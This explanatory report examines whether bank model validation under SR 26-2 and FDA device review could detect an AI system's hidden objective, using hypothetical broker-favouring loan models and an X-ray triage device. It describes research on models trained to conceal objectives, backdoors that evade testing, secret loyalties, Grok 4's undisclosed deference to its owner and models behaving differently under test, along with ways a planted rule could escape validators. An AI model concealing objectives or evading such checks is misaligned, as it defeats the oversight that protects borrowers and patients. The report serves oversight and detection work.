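# Could bank model risk management and FDA device review detect an AI system's hidden objectives?

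## What a hidden objective is and what the two review systems were built to check

US banks check the mathematical models they use to make loans and measure risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. Both review systems now deal with products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). AI researchers have begun to study a fault that neither was originally designed to find, in which an AI system does well on its tests while its behaviour serves an aim that nobody approved. They call such an aim a hidden objective. Whether a bank or the FDA would notice one depends on who checks, what they look at, and what kind of thing a hidden objective is.

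### Who does the checking, and against what harm

Model risk management is a bank's process for developing, validating, monitoring and governing the models it relies on. Validation means checking that a model performs as expected for its stated use. The bank or someone it hires generally does this before the model is first used, and the bank monitors the model's performance afterwards. The people who criticise the model should be expert, independent enough to stay objective, and senior enough to force changes. Government examiners supervise the bank but do not validate its models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997. The current text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 from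 2011. It defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The harm it addresses is a bank losing money, misstating its accounts or making bad decisions because it trusted a faulty or misapplied number.

FDA device review dates from 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, partly because of concern about harm from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device (Tarver, 2026, *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*). The law is meant to provide reasonable assurance that devices are safe and effective. Manufacturers gather the evidence and FDA staff judge it before sale, with closer scrutiny for riskier devices. The agency can also act on problems that appear once patients are using a device. The FDA's archivist, whom Tarver quotes, credits the law with getting "useless, dangerous, and fraudulent devices" off the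 market, so the agency has long dealt with dishonest sellers. A device with a hidden objective of its own is a different problem, because the seller may not know about it either.

### How an AI system gets its behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training. A procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers come close to the right answers in a set of examples. The examples might be past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, or X-rays and what radiologists found in them. Developers then test the model on data they did not use in training. In another training method, reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, receives rewards or penalties, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned a reward.

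The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a foundation model as a model trained on large, mostly unlabelled datasets that works across many tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular use, such as reading loan files. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's foundation model may know its own training data well but know little about what the model learned earlier.

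Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known example. Agentic AI plans and uses tools to take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, instead of only returning an output to a person.

How much a checker can learn about a model depends on access. With black-box access, the checker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and its internal activity while it computes. The FDA glossary uses "black-box" differently, for any system whose workings are hard to understand, so a bank could have full white-box access to a model that is a black box by that definition. Banks that buy their models often don't have full white-box access. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may keep the code, data and methodology proprietary.

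### When "objective" is the right word

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes what an AI system does, differs from its approved purpose, and is not disclosed to the people who check the system. "Objective" here means a pattern of behaviour and does not imply a mind with wishes. A system has an objective if it adapts to changing circumstances in ways that keep leading to the same outcome, such as taking another route when one is blocked.

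Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, deliberately built an AI system with a hidden objective so that teams of auditors could practise finding it. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second AI that scores answers in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They taught a Claude model that all 52 mistakes were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit, which would not have happened if it had only learned 47 separate habits. Only the information that reward models score them highly connects the 52 behaviours, so Anthropic concluded that the model's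 objective was a high score. At first, the model readily admitted this when asked. The objective became hidden only after the researchers trained the model further to conceal it.

A conventional credit score cannot do this. It takes an applicant's data and returns a number. Somebody can still plant a rule in it, such as one that adds 20 points if the application carries a certain broker's code, but the aim belongs to the person who planted the rule, not to the score. If the broker's code changes, the rule stops working, and the score does not find another way to recognise the broker's clients.

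Planted rules can still do serious harm, even in software without AI. In January 2020, the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced a settlement with Practice Fusion, which made software that doctors used to keep patient records. Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an on-screen alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, but to doctors it looked like neutral medical advice. The government also alleged that drug companies had chosen the guidelines behind some alerts and the criteria that triggered them.

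Machine learning makes a planted rule easier to conceal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier could plant a mechanism for changing the classifier's decisions that the bank's tests would not reveal.

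Errors, performance drift and user misuse are more familiar faults that can look like a hidden objective from the outside. An error serves no goal. For example, a model that misreads blurred payslips will refuse some good borrowers and accept some bad ones, and the cases have only the blur in common. Performance drift occurs when incoming data stop resembling the training data, as when a recession changes who defaults. Accuracy then falls even if the model is locked, meaning that its weights no longer change. In user misuse, the aim belongs to a person outside the system. A loan officer who enters false incomes, for instance, will get bad loans through a model that is working exactly as approved.

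Bias is harder to distinguish from a hidden objective. The FDA glossary defines bias as a systematic deviation in a model's outputs for certain groups compared with others, and traces it to sources such as the training data and the developers' choices. A hidden aim to help or harm a group would produce the same kind of deviation. The cause differs, because bias is a by-product of how developers built the model and does not adjust itself to keep one group's results low. A reviewer cannot tell the two apart from a single table of results by group.

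### Aims that people implant and aims that arise in training

Hidden objectives can have two origins, and the first is that a person puts one there. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term "secret loyalty" for a model that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a government, a company or an executive. Some secret loyalties operate only when the model is given a password, while others operate in every conversation. The model's behaviour can range from one pre-set action to whatever it judges would help the actor most. A pre-set action is close to the planted rule in a credit score, whereas a model that uses its own judgement to help the actor has an objective in the full sense.

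An aim may also arise in training without anyone intending it. *How do secret loyalties differ* gives the example of misinterpreted concepts, where the developers meant to teach one thing and the model learned something close to it. Reinforcement learning can produce such aims because it strengthens whatever earns reward, and the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work arguing that training on human feedback will encourage models to exploit flaws in their rewards and to develop misaligned internal goals. That work predicts these outcomes but does not measure how often they have occurred.

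One public case of such undisclosed behaviour in a commercial product involves Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. The behaviour may have been a narrow habit rather than an objective.

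The origin of a hidden objective matters to a reviewer because a person who implants one has a motive and may leave a trail of payments, messages and altered files. In the Practice Fusion case, for example, there was a kickback for investigators to find. An objective that arose in training leaves no such trail, and a vendor unaware of it can honestly deny it. The questionnaires and signed statements that both review systems partly depend on are then little help in detecting it.

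### Two hypothetical cases

The first case is a loan-underwriting model, which a vendor sells to a bank to help it decide who gets a loan and on what terms. The model quietly favours applicants sent by one broker. It comes in two versions.

In the first version, it is a conventional credit score with a planted rule. Applications from the broker share some feature, perhaps a code or a way of filling in a field, and the formula favours them by adding the same number of points whenever that feature is present.

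The second version is a language-model agent that reads the application, asks for missing documents, checks employment records and writes a recommendation. It could help the broker's clients in many ways, such as asking them fewer questions, accepting an old payslip, or describing a gap in employment as a career change. If the bank standardised the questions, the agent could favour those clients in the written summary instead. This version can have an objective in the full sense, but it falls outside SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

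The second case is a chest X-ray triage device. Hospitals use triage software to sort the queue so that radiologists read likely emergencies first. This device lowers the urgency of scans from patients of one insurer. A radiologist still reads every scan, so no diagnosis is missing from the record, but some patients wait longer, which can be dangerous for someone with a collapsed lung. An ordinary image classifier would do this through a planted rule. A device built on a foundation model could be more like the loan agent.

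An X-ray device might receive the name of a patient's insurer in the data that travel with the scan. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the image itself also carries some information about insurance. The study used only scans with no recorded abnormality, and only patients under 65, since older Americans mostly have public insurance. The best model distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of about 0.70. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the insurance labels at random, performance fell to about 0.5. Models given only age, race and sex reached 0.59 at best, which suggests that the image adds information beyond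 those three.

The signal is real but weak, and it separates two broad kinds of insurance cover, not one insurer from another. A device relying on the image alone would identify its targets poorly. But deleting the insurer's name from the data would not remove the signal entirely, and Chen and colleagues warn that models often reconstruct a deleted variable from the remaining data.

A reviewer who found that one insurer's patients fared worse would still need to rule out ordinary explanations, such as differences in age. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares results by type of insurance across 117 models. Within hospitals, 116 of them showed a significant difference in false-positive rate, the share of people without a condition whom the model flags as having it. But patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of scans from people on Medicare, the public programme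 mainly for older Americans, and 32% of scans from people with private insurance. When the comparison also held age fixed, only 18 models showed a significant difference. Age therefore explained most of the gaps, and a maker challenged over the triage device could plausibly offer the same explanation.

Each document a validator reads and each test a device maker submits can be judged by whether it would come out differently if the hidden objective were present. Suppose a reviewer runs the same check on two copies of the loan model or the X-ray device, identical except that only one has the hidden objective, or the planted rule that carries it out. If the results match, the check provides no evidence about the objective, however careful it was and however much it revealed about accuracy. The results may match because the check never covers the cases that matter, or because the system behaves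 differently under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

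## Validating a bank model step by step

Suppose a large bank is about to buy the first version of the loan model, the conventional credit score, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The vendor has planted a rule that adds 20 points to every application from one broker, who sends the bank 2% of its applicants. The bank's validator doesn't know about the rule and has no reason to distrust the vendor.

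### What the agencies kept and dropped in 2026

For fifteen years banks organised validation around the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. It defines model risk as the potential harm from basing decisions on model results that are wrong or misused. The guidance gives two main causes. A model may contain errors that make its outputs inaccurate when judged against its design objective, or people may use a sound model wrongly. The broker rule fits the first cause, because the bank wants applicants ranked by risk and the rule moves some of them up for another reason. A validator therefore doesn't need the concept of a hidden objective to treat the rule as a fault, but finding the rule is difficult.

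SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts. Evaluating conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended once the bank is using it. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. SR 26-2 keeps all three parts, along with effective challenge, its term for criticism of a model by independent experts. But it is much shorter than the 2011 text, and several of the changes matter for the broker case.

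One is the definition of a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC counted almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates as a model. They said a model has input, processing and reporting parts, and told banks to validate all three. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The credit score itself is still a model. But the vendor could put the 20 points in a separate program that adjusts the score after the formula has run, and a bank that read the new definition literally might not validate that program. The Federal Reserve adds that banks should decide on suitable controls for tools outside the guidance, which include generative and agentic AI.

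The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced SR 26-2, also describes the new guidance as most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. A dishonest vendor might prefer small banks anyway, since they are less likely to employ people who could analyse a credit-scoring model in detail.

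SR 26-2 also has less force than the 2011 guidance. Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote makes an exception where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who learned that the bank had skipped a test capable of exposing the broker rule could not criticise the bank for this unless the exception applied. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations", so banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it.

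The agencies also narrowed the harm covered, from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 text listed damage to a bank's reputation among the results of model risk, but the list in SR 26-2 omits it. Favouritism towards one broker might lose the bank little money on bad loans but do considerable damage to its reputation.

### Statement of purpose, inventory and materiality

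Development normally begins with a written statement of the model's purpose, which the validator reads to learn what would count as the model working. For this score, the stated purpose might be to rank car loan applicants by their chance of falling three payments behind within two years. A dishonest vendor would write the same statement as an honest one, so it provides no evidence about the broker rule.

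The specification can still make later evidence more useful if the bank helps write it. For example, the bank could add that two applicants with the same finances must get the same score whoever submitted their applications. If such applicants' scores differed by broker, that would breach the specification, and the vendor would find it harder to dismiss the difference as a quirk of the data.

The bank next enters the model in its inventory. In 2011 the Federal Reserve suggested that an inventory list the type and source of each input, the date of the last update and the people responsible for development and validation. SR 26-2 lets the bank decide what to include, as long as there is enough information to understand the risks. If the broker's code is among the inputs, the validator has a reason to investigate, because it is not obvious why a formula for predicting repayment should depend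 on who sent the application. There may be an innocent explanation, since loans from some sources go bad more often. But if the rule responds to something subtler, such as a double space after the employer's name, the list of inputs will look normal.

The bank then rates the model's materiality, which determines how thoroughly the bank will validate it. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on the model. The bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio. A score that decides most of its consumer lending would rate highly and get a full review. If the bank uses the score only for a small line of loans, it may rate the model immaterial and only record it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

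This rating measures what the bank could lose, so it can be low even when somebody else could gain a lot by corrupting the model. For example, a broker could make a very good living from a portfolio that is too small for the bank to worry about.

### Conceptual soundness

At this step the validator looks inside the model, or at least reads the documents that describe it. The 2011 guidance told validators to review the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and to analyse how key assumptions and variables affect the output. SR 26-2 is less detailed. It says that examining a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and offers "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives.

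Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe this work in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, drawing on their experience of managing it. Validators ask business experts which variables should predict default, then check which ones the model relies on. They may also test whether a variable still matters once others are taken into account. An applicant's location, for instance, may be correlated with default but stop mattering once the validator accounts for income and credit history. The same test would work on a broker's code. If the broker's clients repay no better than other people with the same finances, nothing justifies giving the code any weight.

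How clearly the rule shows depends on the form of the model. Sudjianto and Zhang favour models that a person can read directly, and one kind has the form

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ).

Here f(x) is the score and g₀ is the overall average. Each gⱼ is the contribution of a single input, such as income, and each gⱼₗ is the extra contribution of two inputs in combination. The validator can plot every term. If the broker's code is an input, its plot will be flat for every broker except one, where it will show a 20-point jump that any careful reviewer would notice.

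A vendor could hide the rule by making it depend on three inputs at once, such as a particular branch, loan length and way of writing the employer's name. Models of this kind usually allow interactions between only two inputs, and a model with that limit could not contain such a rule. But if the validator uses single inputs and pairs to summarise a more complex model, a rule that applies only to a rare combination of three would leave faint traces in the summary.

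Validators of complex models often use tools such as SHAP, which estimate each input's share of a prediction after the model has been built. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that these tools are approximations and may not explain the model accurately. Even with an accurate tool, a validator who looks only at averages can miss the broker rule. The broker submits 2% of applications, so the rule raises the average score by 0.4 points. Relative to that average, it moves each of the broker's clients up by 19.6 points and everyone else down by 0.4. The average size of these movements, a common measure of an input's importance, is about 0.8 points. The broker's code would rank near the bottom, below inputs that move most applicants by several points. The same tool applied to a single application from the broker would show the 19.6-point increase.

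National banks used to face a stricter expectation on this point. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a 2021 booklet for examiners, gives credit underwriting as an example of a use that calls for a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". To meet that expectation, a validator would have had to explain any 20-point jump. The OCC rescinded the booklet in the 2026 bulletin that announced the new guidance, also titled *Model Risk Management*, and SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence.

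Sudjianto and Zhang note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. But the broker rule works by approving people, and approved applicants have no refusal to ask about. An applicant who applied without the broker and narrowly missed the cut-off might truthfully be told that their income was too low or their credit history too short.

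### Developmental testing

Developers test a model before anyone uses it, and the validator reviews the results and may run more tests. SR 26-2 mentions out-of-sample testing, which uses loans that weren't used to build the model, and out-of-time testing, which uses loans from a different period. Both show whether the model predicts well beyond the data used to build it. Neither test would reveal much about the broker, whose clients are too few to affect the overall figures.

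Tests that change the inputs are more promising. The 2011 guidance recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the validator makes small changes to the inputs and checks whether the output changes by a reasonable amount. It also suggested varying several inputs together to find unexpected interactions. The agencies had unstable models in mind, but the method would also find planted rules. SR 26-2 does not mention sensitivity analysis, but nothing in it discourages banks from continuing to use it.

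Sudjianto and Zhang describe a related check called invariance testing, where the validator changes something that should be irrelevant, such as the formatting of application data, and confirms that the output stays the same. In the broker case, the validator could take a real application, replace the broker's code with another and score it again. If two otherwise identical applications scored 20 points apart, the vendor would find the difference hard to explain.

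The test works only if the validator changes the right field. Adding small random noise to income or debt, a common test of a model's stability, would never change the broker's code. Trying every value of every field, one field at a time, would catch a rule that depends on a single field. If a rule depends on three fields out of 40, there are 9,880 sets of three to try, and with ten possible values per field that makes nearly 10 million combinations. A computer can easily score that many applications if the vendor permits it, so an exhaustive search is feasible when the fields have fixed options. It is not feasible for free text, because a name or an address can be spelled in endless ways. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a sufficiently skilled supplier could hide a mechanism that no practical amount of this testing would find.

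### Outcomes analysis

After the bank has lent money for a while, the validator can compare the scores with whether borrowers repaid. One method is back-testing, which compares the model's forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use to build it. In 2011 the agencies told banks to set an expected range around the forecasts and investigate when results fell outside it. SR 26-2 is looser but keeps the idea that "persistent deviations" beyond a bank's own thresholds may call for changes to the model.

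To see how the broker rule would affect these results, assume that every 20 points on the score doubles the odds of repayment, and that the broker's clients would have been scored correctly without the bonus. Suppose 10,000 loans have a score that implies odds of 20 to 1, or a default rate of 4.8%, and 200 of them came through the broker. Those 200 borrowers' true odds are only 10 to 1, so 9.1% of them will default.

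| Loans at this score | Number | Defaults forecast | Defaults expected in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the broker | 200 | 10 | 18 |
| From everyone else | 9,800 | 467 | 467 |
| All | 10,000 | 476 | 485 |

(The forecasts do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Overall, the 10,000 loans have nine more defaults than forecast, a difference no validator would investigate. Among the broker's clients, defaults are nearly double the forecast. The evidence is in the bank's own records, but people will see it only if they sort the loans by broker.

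Sorting loans into groups is ordinary practice. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend breaking down a model's errors by segment, such as region, loan type or credit score. They also suggest using a computer to find clusters of similar borrowers for whom the model does badly, which could reveal the broker's clients if they have something in common besides the broker. A bank that already tracks losses by broker, perhaps to decide which brokers to keep, would have a better chance of finding them than one that relies on the usual segments.

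SR 26-2 also mentions outlier analysis, which means examining the cases where forecast and result are furthest apart. A validator might pull the files of borrowers who had good scores but defaulted. In the example, the broker's name would appear on about one in 27 of these files, compared with the one in 50 expected from the broker's share of loans. A person reading the files would be unlikely to notice the difference.

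All of this assumes that the bonus makes the scores less accurate. Suppose instead that the broker sends unusually reliable borrowers, whom the original formula underrated by 20 points. The planted rule would then make the scores more accurate, and outcomes analysis would support it. The bank would still be using a rule it never approved, put there for the broker's benefit. Outcomes analysis can reveal favouritism only to the extent that it leads to bad predictions. It also can't cover people the bank refused, because the bank has no repayment records for them.

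### Ongoing monitoring and benchmarks

Monitoring mainly detects change. Validators compare current applicants with those in the data used to build the model, and current error rates with earlier ones, and investigate when a difference passes a set limit. If the vendor had added the broker rule in an update six months after the bank began using the score, the broker's approval rate would have jumped, and a bank that tracked that rate could investigate what changed on that date. But if the rule was present from the first day, it is part of the baseline. The broker's approval rate stays about the same from year to year, so the model appears stable.

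In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC also described two controls that SR 26-2 does not mention. One allowed only approved people to change computer code and required a record of every change. That would help against a bank employee who added the rule after approval, but not against a rule already in the product when the vendor delivered it.

The other was the analysis of overrides, where staff set aside the model's output and use their own judgement. An experienced loan officer might learn to distrust this broker's clients and start refusing them despite their good scores. If those refusals proved wise, that would have been a sign under the 2011 guidance that the model needed revision. The validator could therefore learn from overrides what staff have noticed, even when no single officer has enough evidence to accuse anyone. The OCC also warned about excessive overrides in its 1997 credit-scoring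 guidance, which it has since rescinded.

The 2011 text also called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. This change matters less than the loss of override analysis, because an annual review that repeated the same accuracy tests would still miss the rule.

Benchmarking is probably the most useful tool for a validator who cannot see the formula. The bank builds a second model, which the OCC calls a benchmark or challenger model, and compares its scores with the vendor's. A challenger trained on the bank's own repayment records should not give the broker's clients a bonus, so the vendor's scores would average about 20 points higher than the challenger's for those clients and about the same for everyone else. The validator would still have to look for this pattern, since any two credit models disagree about many individuals. But the search is easier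 than in outcomes analysis, because the validator can compare scores before anyone defaults and can include rejected applicants. A challenger trained to imitate the vendor's past scores would reproduce the bonus, so the comparison would not reveal it.

### Effective challenge

The steps so far depend heavily on what the validator chooses to examine. The guidance on effective challenge deals with the people who make those choices. In 2011 the agencies said that effective challenge required incentives, competence and influence, and suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The 2026 version refers to expertise, independence and standing, and omits the suggestion about pay.

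Independence from the developer is valuable here because a vendor shouldn't certify its own score. But an independent validator won't necessarily suspect a hidden objective. The OCC observed that developers and validators have similar skills and tend to consult one another informally, which can weaken their separation. If they think about models the same way, they may also both assume that a fault is a mistake rather than deliberate.

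Staff who use the model can also challenge it, but they may have little wish to challenge this one. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies observed that users are less inclined to question results that work in their favour, a point SR 26-2 leaves out. A sales team that earns more when the bank makes more loans will be happy with a broker whose clients keep getting approved. Rival brokers and refused applicants have a reason to complain, but they are outside the bank and can't see the scores.

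A good challenger could overcome much of this by asking who would profit if the score were wrong, and how that person would arrange it. The challenger would quickly think of brokers, and then of a test that swaps their codes. A validator is free to ask this question under either guidance, but neither prompts it, and SR 26-2 never uses the word "fraud".

### When the vendor keeps the formula

Banks buy many of their models and may never receive the code, data or methodology behind them. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for banks to understand a vendor's model, including its design and development data, and to keep checking its performance.

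In the broker case, this removes the most direct evidence. The validator cannot read the formula or plot its terms, and must evaluate conceptual soundness from documents the vendor wrote, which would describe the score as the vendor wants the bank to understand it. The vendor's test results could be accurate and still not mention the broker.

The 2011 guidance was more demanding. The agencies expected banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed the product, test results and a statement of its limitations. Banks also had to find out about the data behind the model and whether it resembled their own customers. Where a vendor withheld the code, banks were expected to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. That was good advice for finding a planted rule, because both methods need only the ability to submit applications and read the scores. Sullivan & Cromwell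 describe the 2026 approach to vendors as "a lighter touch". SR 26-2 keeps benchmarking as an option for any model but drops the specific advice to use it when the code is missing.

The vendor cannot withhold the bank's own record of who applied, what score they got and whether they repaid. The bank can use that record to compare brokers and build a challenger model. It can also submit invented applications, unless the contract or the price per score prevents it. A determined validator with no access to the formula therefore has a fair chance of finding a simple rule tied to the broker's code. The chance falls sharply if the rule depends on an obscure combination of inputs, or if the validator has only the vendor's documents and a few months of results.

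### Is validation only a check on accuracy?

These steps could suggest that bank validation tests only accuracy, and the wording of SR 26-2 gives that reading some support. The guidance describes validation as evaluating whether models "perform as expected", and its measures of performance are mostly comparisons between forecasts and results. The word "misalignment" occurs once, and refers to the incentives of staff in different departments. The guidance does not explicitly authorize validators to look for a model's hidden objectives.

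Validation can examine more than a model's overall accuracy. A validator can use an interpretability measure to investigate why the model produced a score, since a model can be accurate for reasons the bank would reject. Outlier analysis draws attention to individual cases that an average would hide. Effective challenge has no fixed list of questions, so an expert can ask hostile ones. "As expected" can also mean more than "accurately" if the bank has written down its expectations, as in the example of a statement of purpose that requires equal treatment of brokers.

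The guidance permits a search for hidden preferences but does not call for one. Two competent validators could both follow SR 26-2, one by swapping the brokers' codes and the other by comparing default rates by region. Only the first would find the rule, but the guidance gives an examiner no basis for preferring that validator's work. This matters more now than it did under SR 11-7, which included several of the techniques most likely to expose the rule. Whether a bank uses them now depends on its own habits.

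### Fair-lending tests as an accidental detector

Banks have also had reason to sort their decisions by group because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of such a characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately. To look for disparate impact, a bank compares approvals, scores or prices between groups and investigates the gaps. This comparison could uncover the broker rule by accident if the broker's clients differed from other applicants in race or sex.

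The size of the effect depends on how many clients the broker has and how much their racial mix differs from that of other applicants. Suppose 90% of the broker's clients are white, compared with 60% of other applicants. If the broker sends 2% of applications, about 3.0% of white applicants and 0.5% of the rest receive the bonus. The rule would then widen the gap in average scores between the two groups by half a point, too little to notice among the many other influences on credit scores. If the broker sends 20% of applications, the rule adds more than four points to the gap, and a bank would have a real chance of tracing it. If the broker's clients have the same racial mix as other applicants, comparing the groups' scores would not reveal the rule, however large the bonus.

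Investigating a gap may be more useful than finding it. The OCC's fair-lending handbook for examiners has appendices on credit scoring, overrides and how to identify marginal transactions. Marginal applicants are those close enough to the line between approval and refusal that 20 points changes the decision. Someone comparing a white applicant who was narrowly approved with a similar black applicant who was refused might notice that the approved applicant came through the broker.

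Federal pressure to run these tests weakened in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation it writes under the Act, effective 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A preference for a broker is intentional, but a broker's clients are not a group that the Act protects, so examiners looking for intentional discrimination would have no reason to check for such a preference. The OCC has deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that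 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

These changes may not last, and they do not bind the states. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, but *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reported in September that mortgage lenders are asking a federal court to strike it down. Banks that lend in states with such rules have a reason to keep comparing groups. Others may continue out of caution, since a later administration could restore the federal rule. But a bank that stops will lose one of the few routine exercises that examine who benefits from a credit score as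 well as how well it predicts.

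## Examining generative and agentic AI in banks

The second version of the loan model is the agent that gathers an applicant's documents and writes a recommendation, which a loan officer accepts or rejects. The vendor built the agent on another company's large language model, and it gets a credit score from a conventional model. The vendor may have trained the agent to favour the broker's clients, or the agent may have acquired the preference by accident, for example if the vendor rewarded quick closings during training and this broker's loans closed quickly.

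The agent could favor the broker's clients without the preference appearing in any single number. It might ask most applicants, but not the broker's clients, to explain a gap in employment. If a payslip shows $4,200 of basic pay and $500 of overtime, the agent might count the overtime only for the broker's clients. A reasonable underwriter could defend each of these choices. Unlike a credit score, the agent also decides what evidence reaches the file, and the loan officer cannot see the answer to a question the agent did not ask.

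### Footnote 3

In a footnote to SR 26-2's definition of a model, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still applies to other AI. For anything it does not cover, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

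The bank therefore has the same legal responsibility for the agent as before, but the agencies no longer describe how to check it. The agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound banking comes from statute, so an examiner could still object if a bank let an unchecked agent run its lending.

The guidance covers the credit score that the loan agent consults, but not the agent itself, which supplies the score's inputs. The score is a model, and the bank would validate it in the usual way. A validator who tests the score with an income of $4,700 will find that it treats someone earning $4,700 correctly, but won't learn who decided to count the overtime. SR 26-2 does mention critically assessing data quality and inputs during testing. A careful validator could use that as a reason to compare the income figures with the payslips, broker by broker, but the bank decides whether the job extends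 that far.

The agent might have escaped the guidance even without the footnote, because SR 26-2 defines models as producing quantitative estimates, and a written recommendation is not obviously a quantitative estimate. A vendor could also exploit the footnote by adding a chatbot that explains the credit score in plain English. A bank in a hurry might then argue that the whole product was generative AI and needed no validation under SR 26-2.

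### The request for information

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Banks, vendors and the public can answer the questions published in such a request. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request in June as still planned and noted that it would impose no rules. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so its questions are not yet public.

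The agencies previously asked about AI in March 2021, when they sought banks' views on governance, risk management and controls, and on the difficulties of developing and managing AI systems, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). Respondents could have raised hidden objectives, but questions that broad would not prompt them to. The 2021 answers are also of little use now, because banks wrote them before vendors were selling language-model agents.

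*New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department published an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services in February, the first two of six planned resources. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

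### The OCC's framework for examiners

The most detailed federal text on these systems is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), issued on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order, the federal government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC notes that its model risk principles apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore more applicable to the systems that footnote 3 left out.

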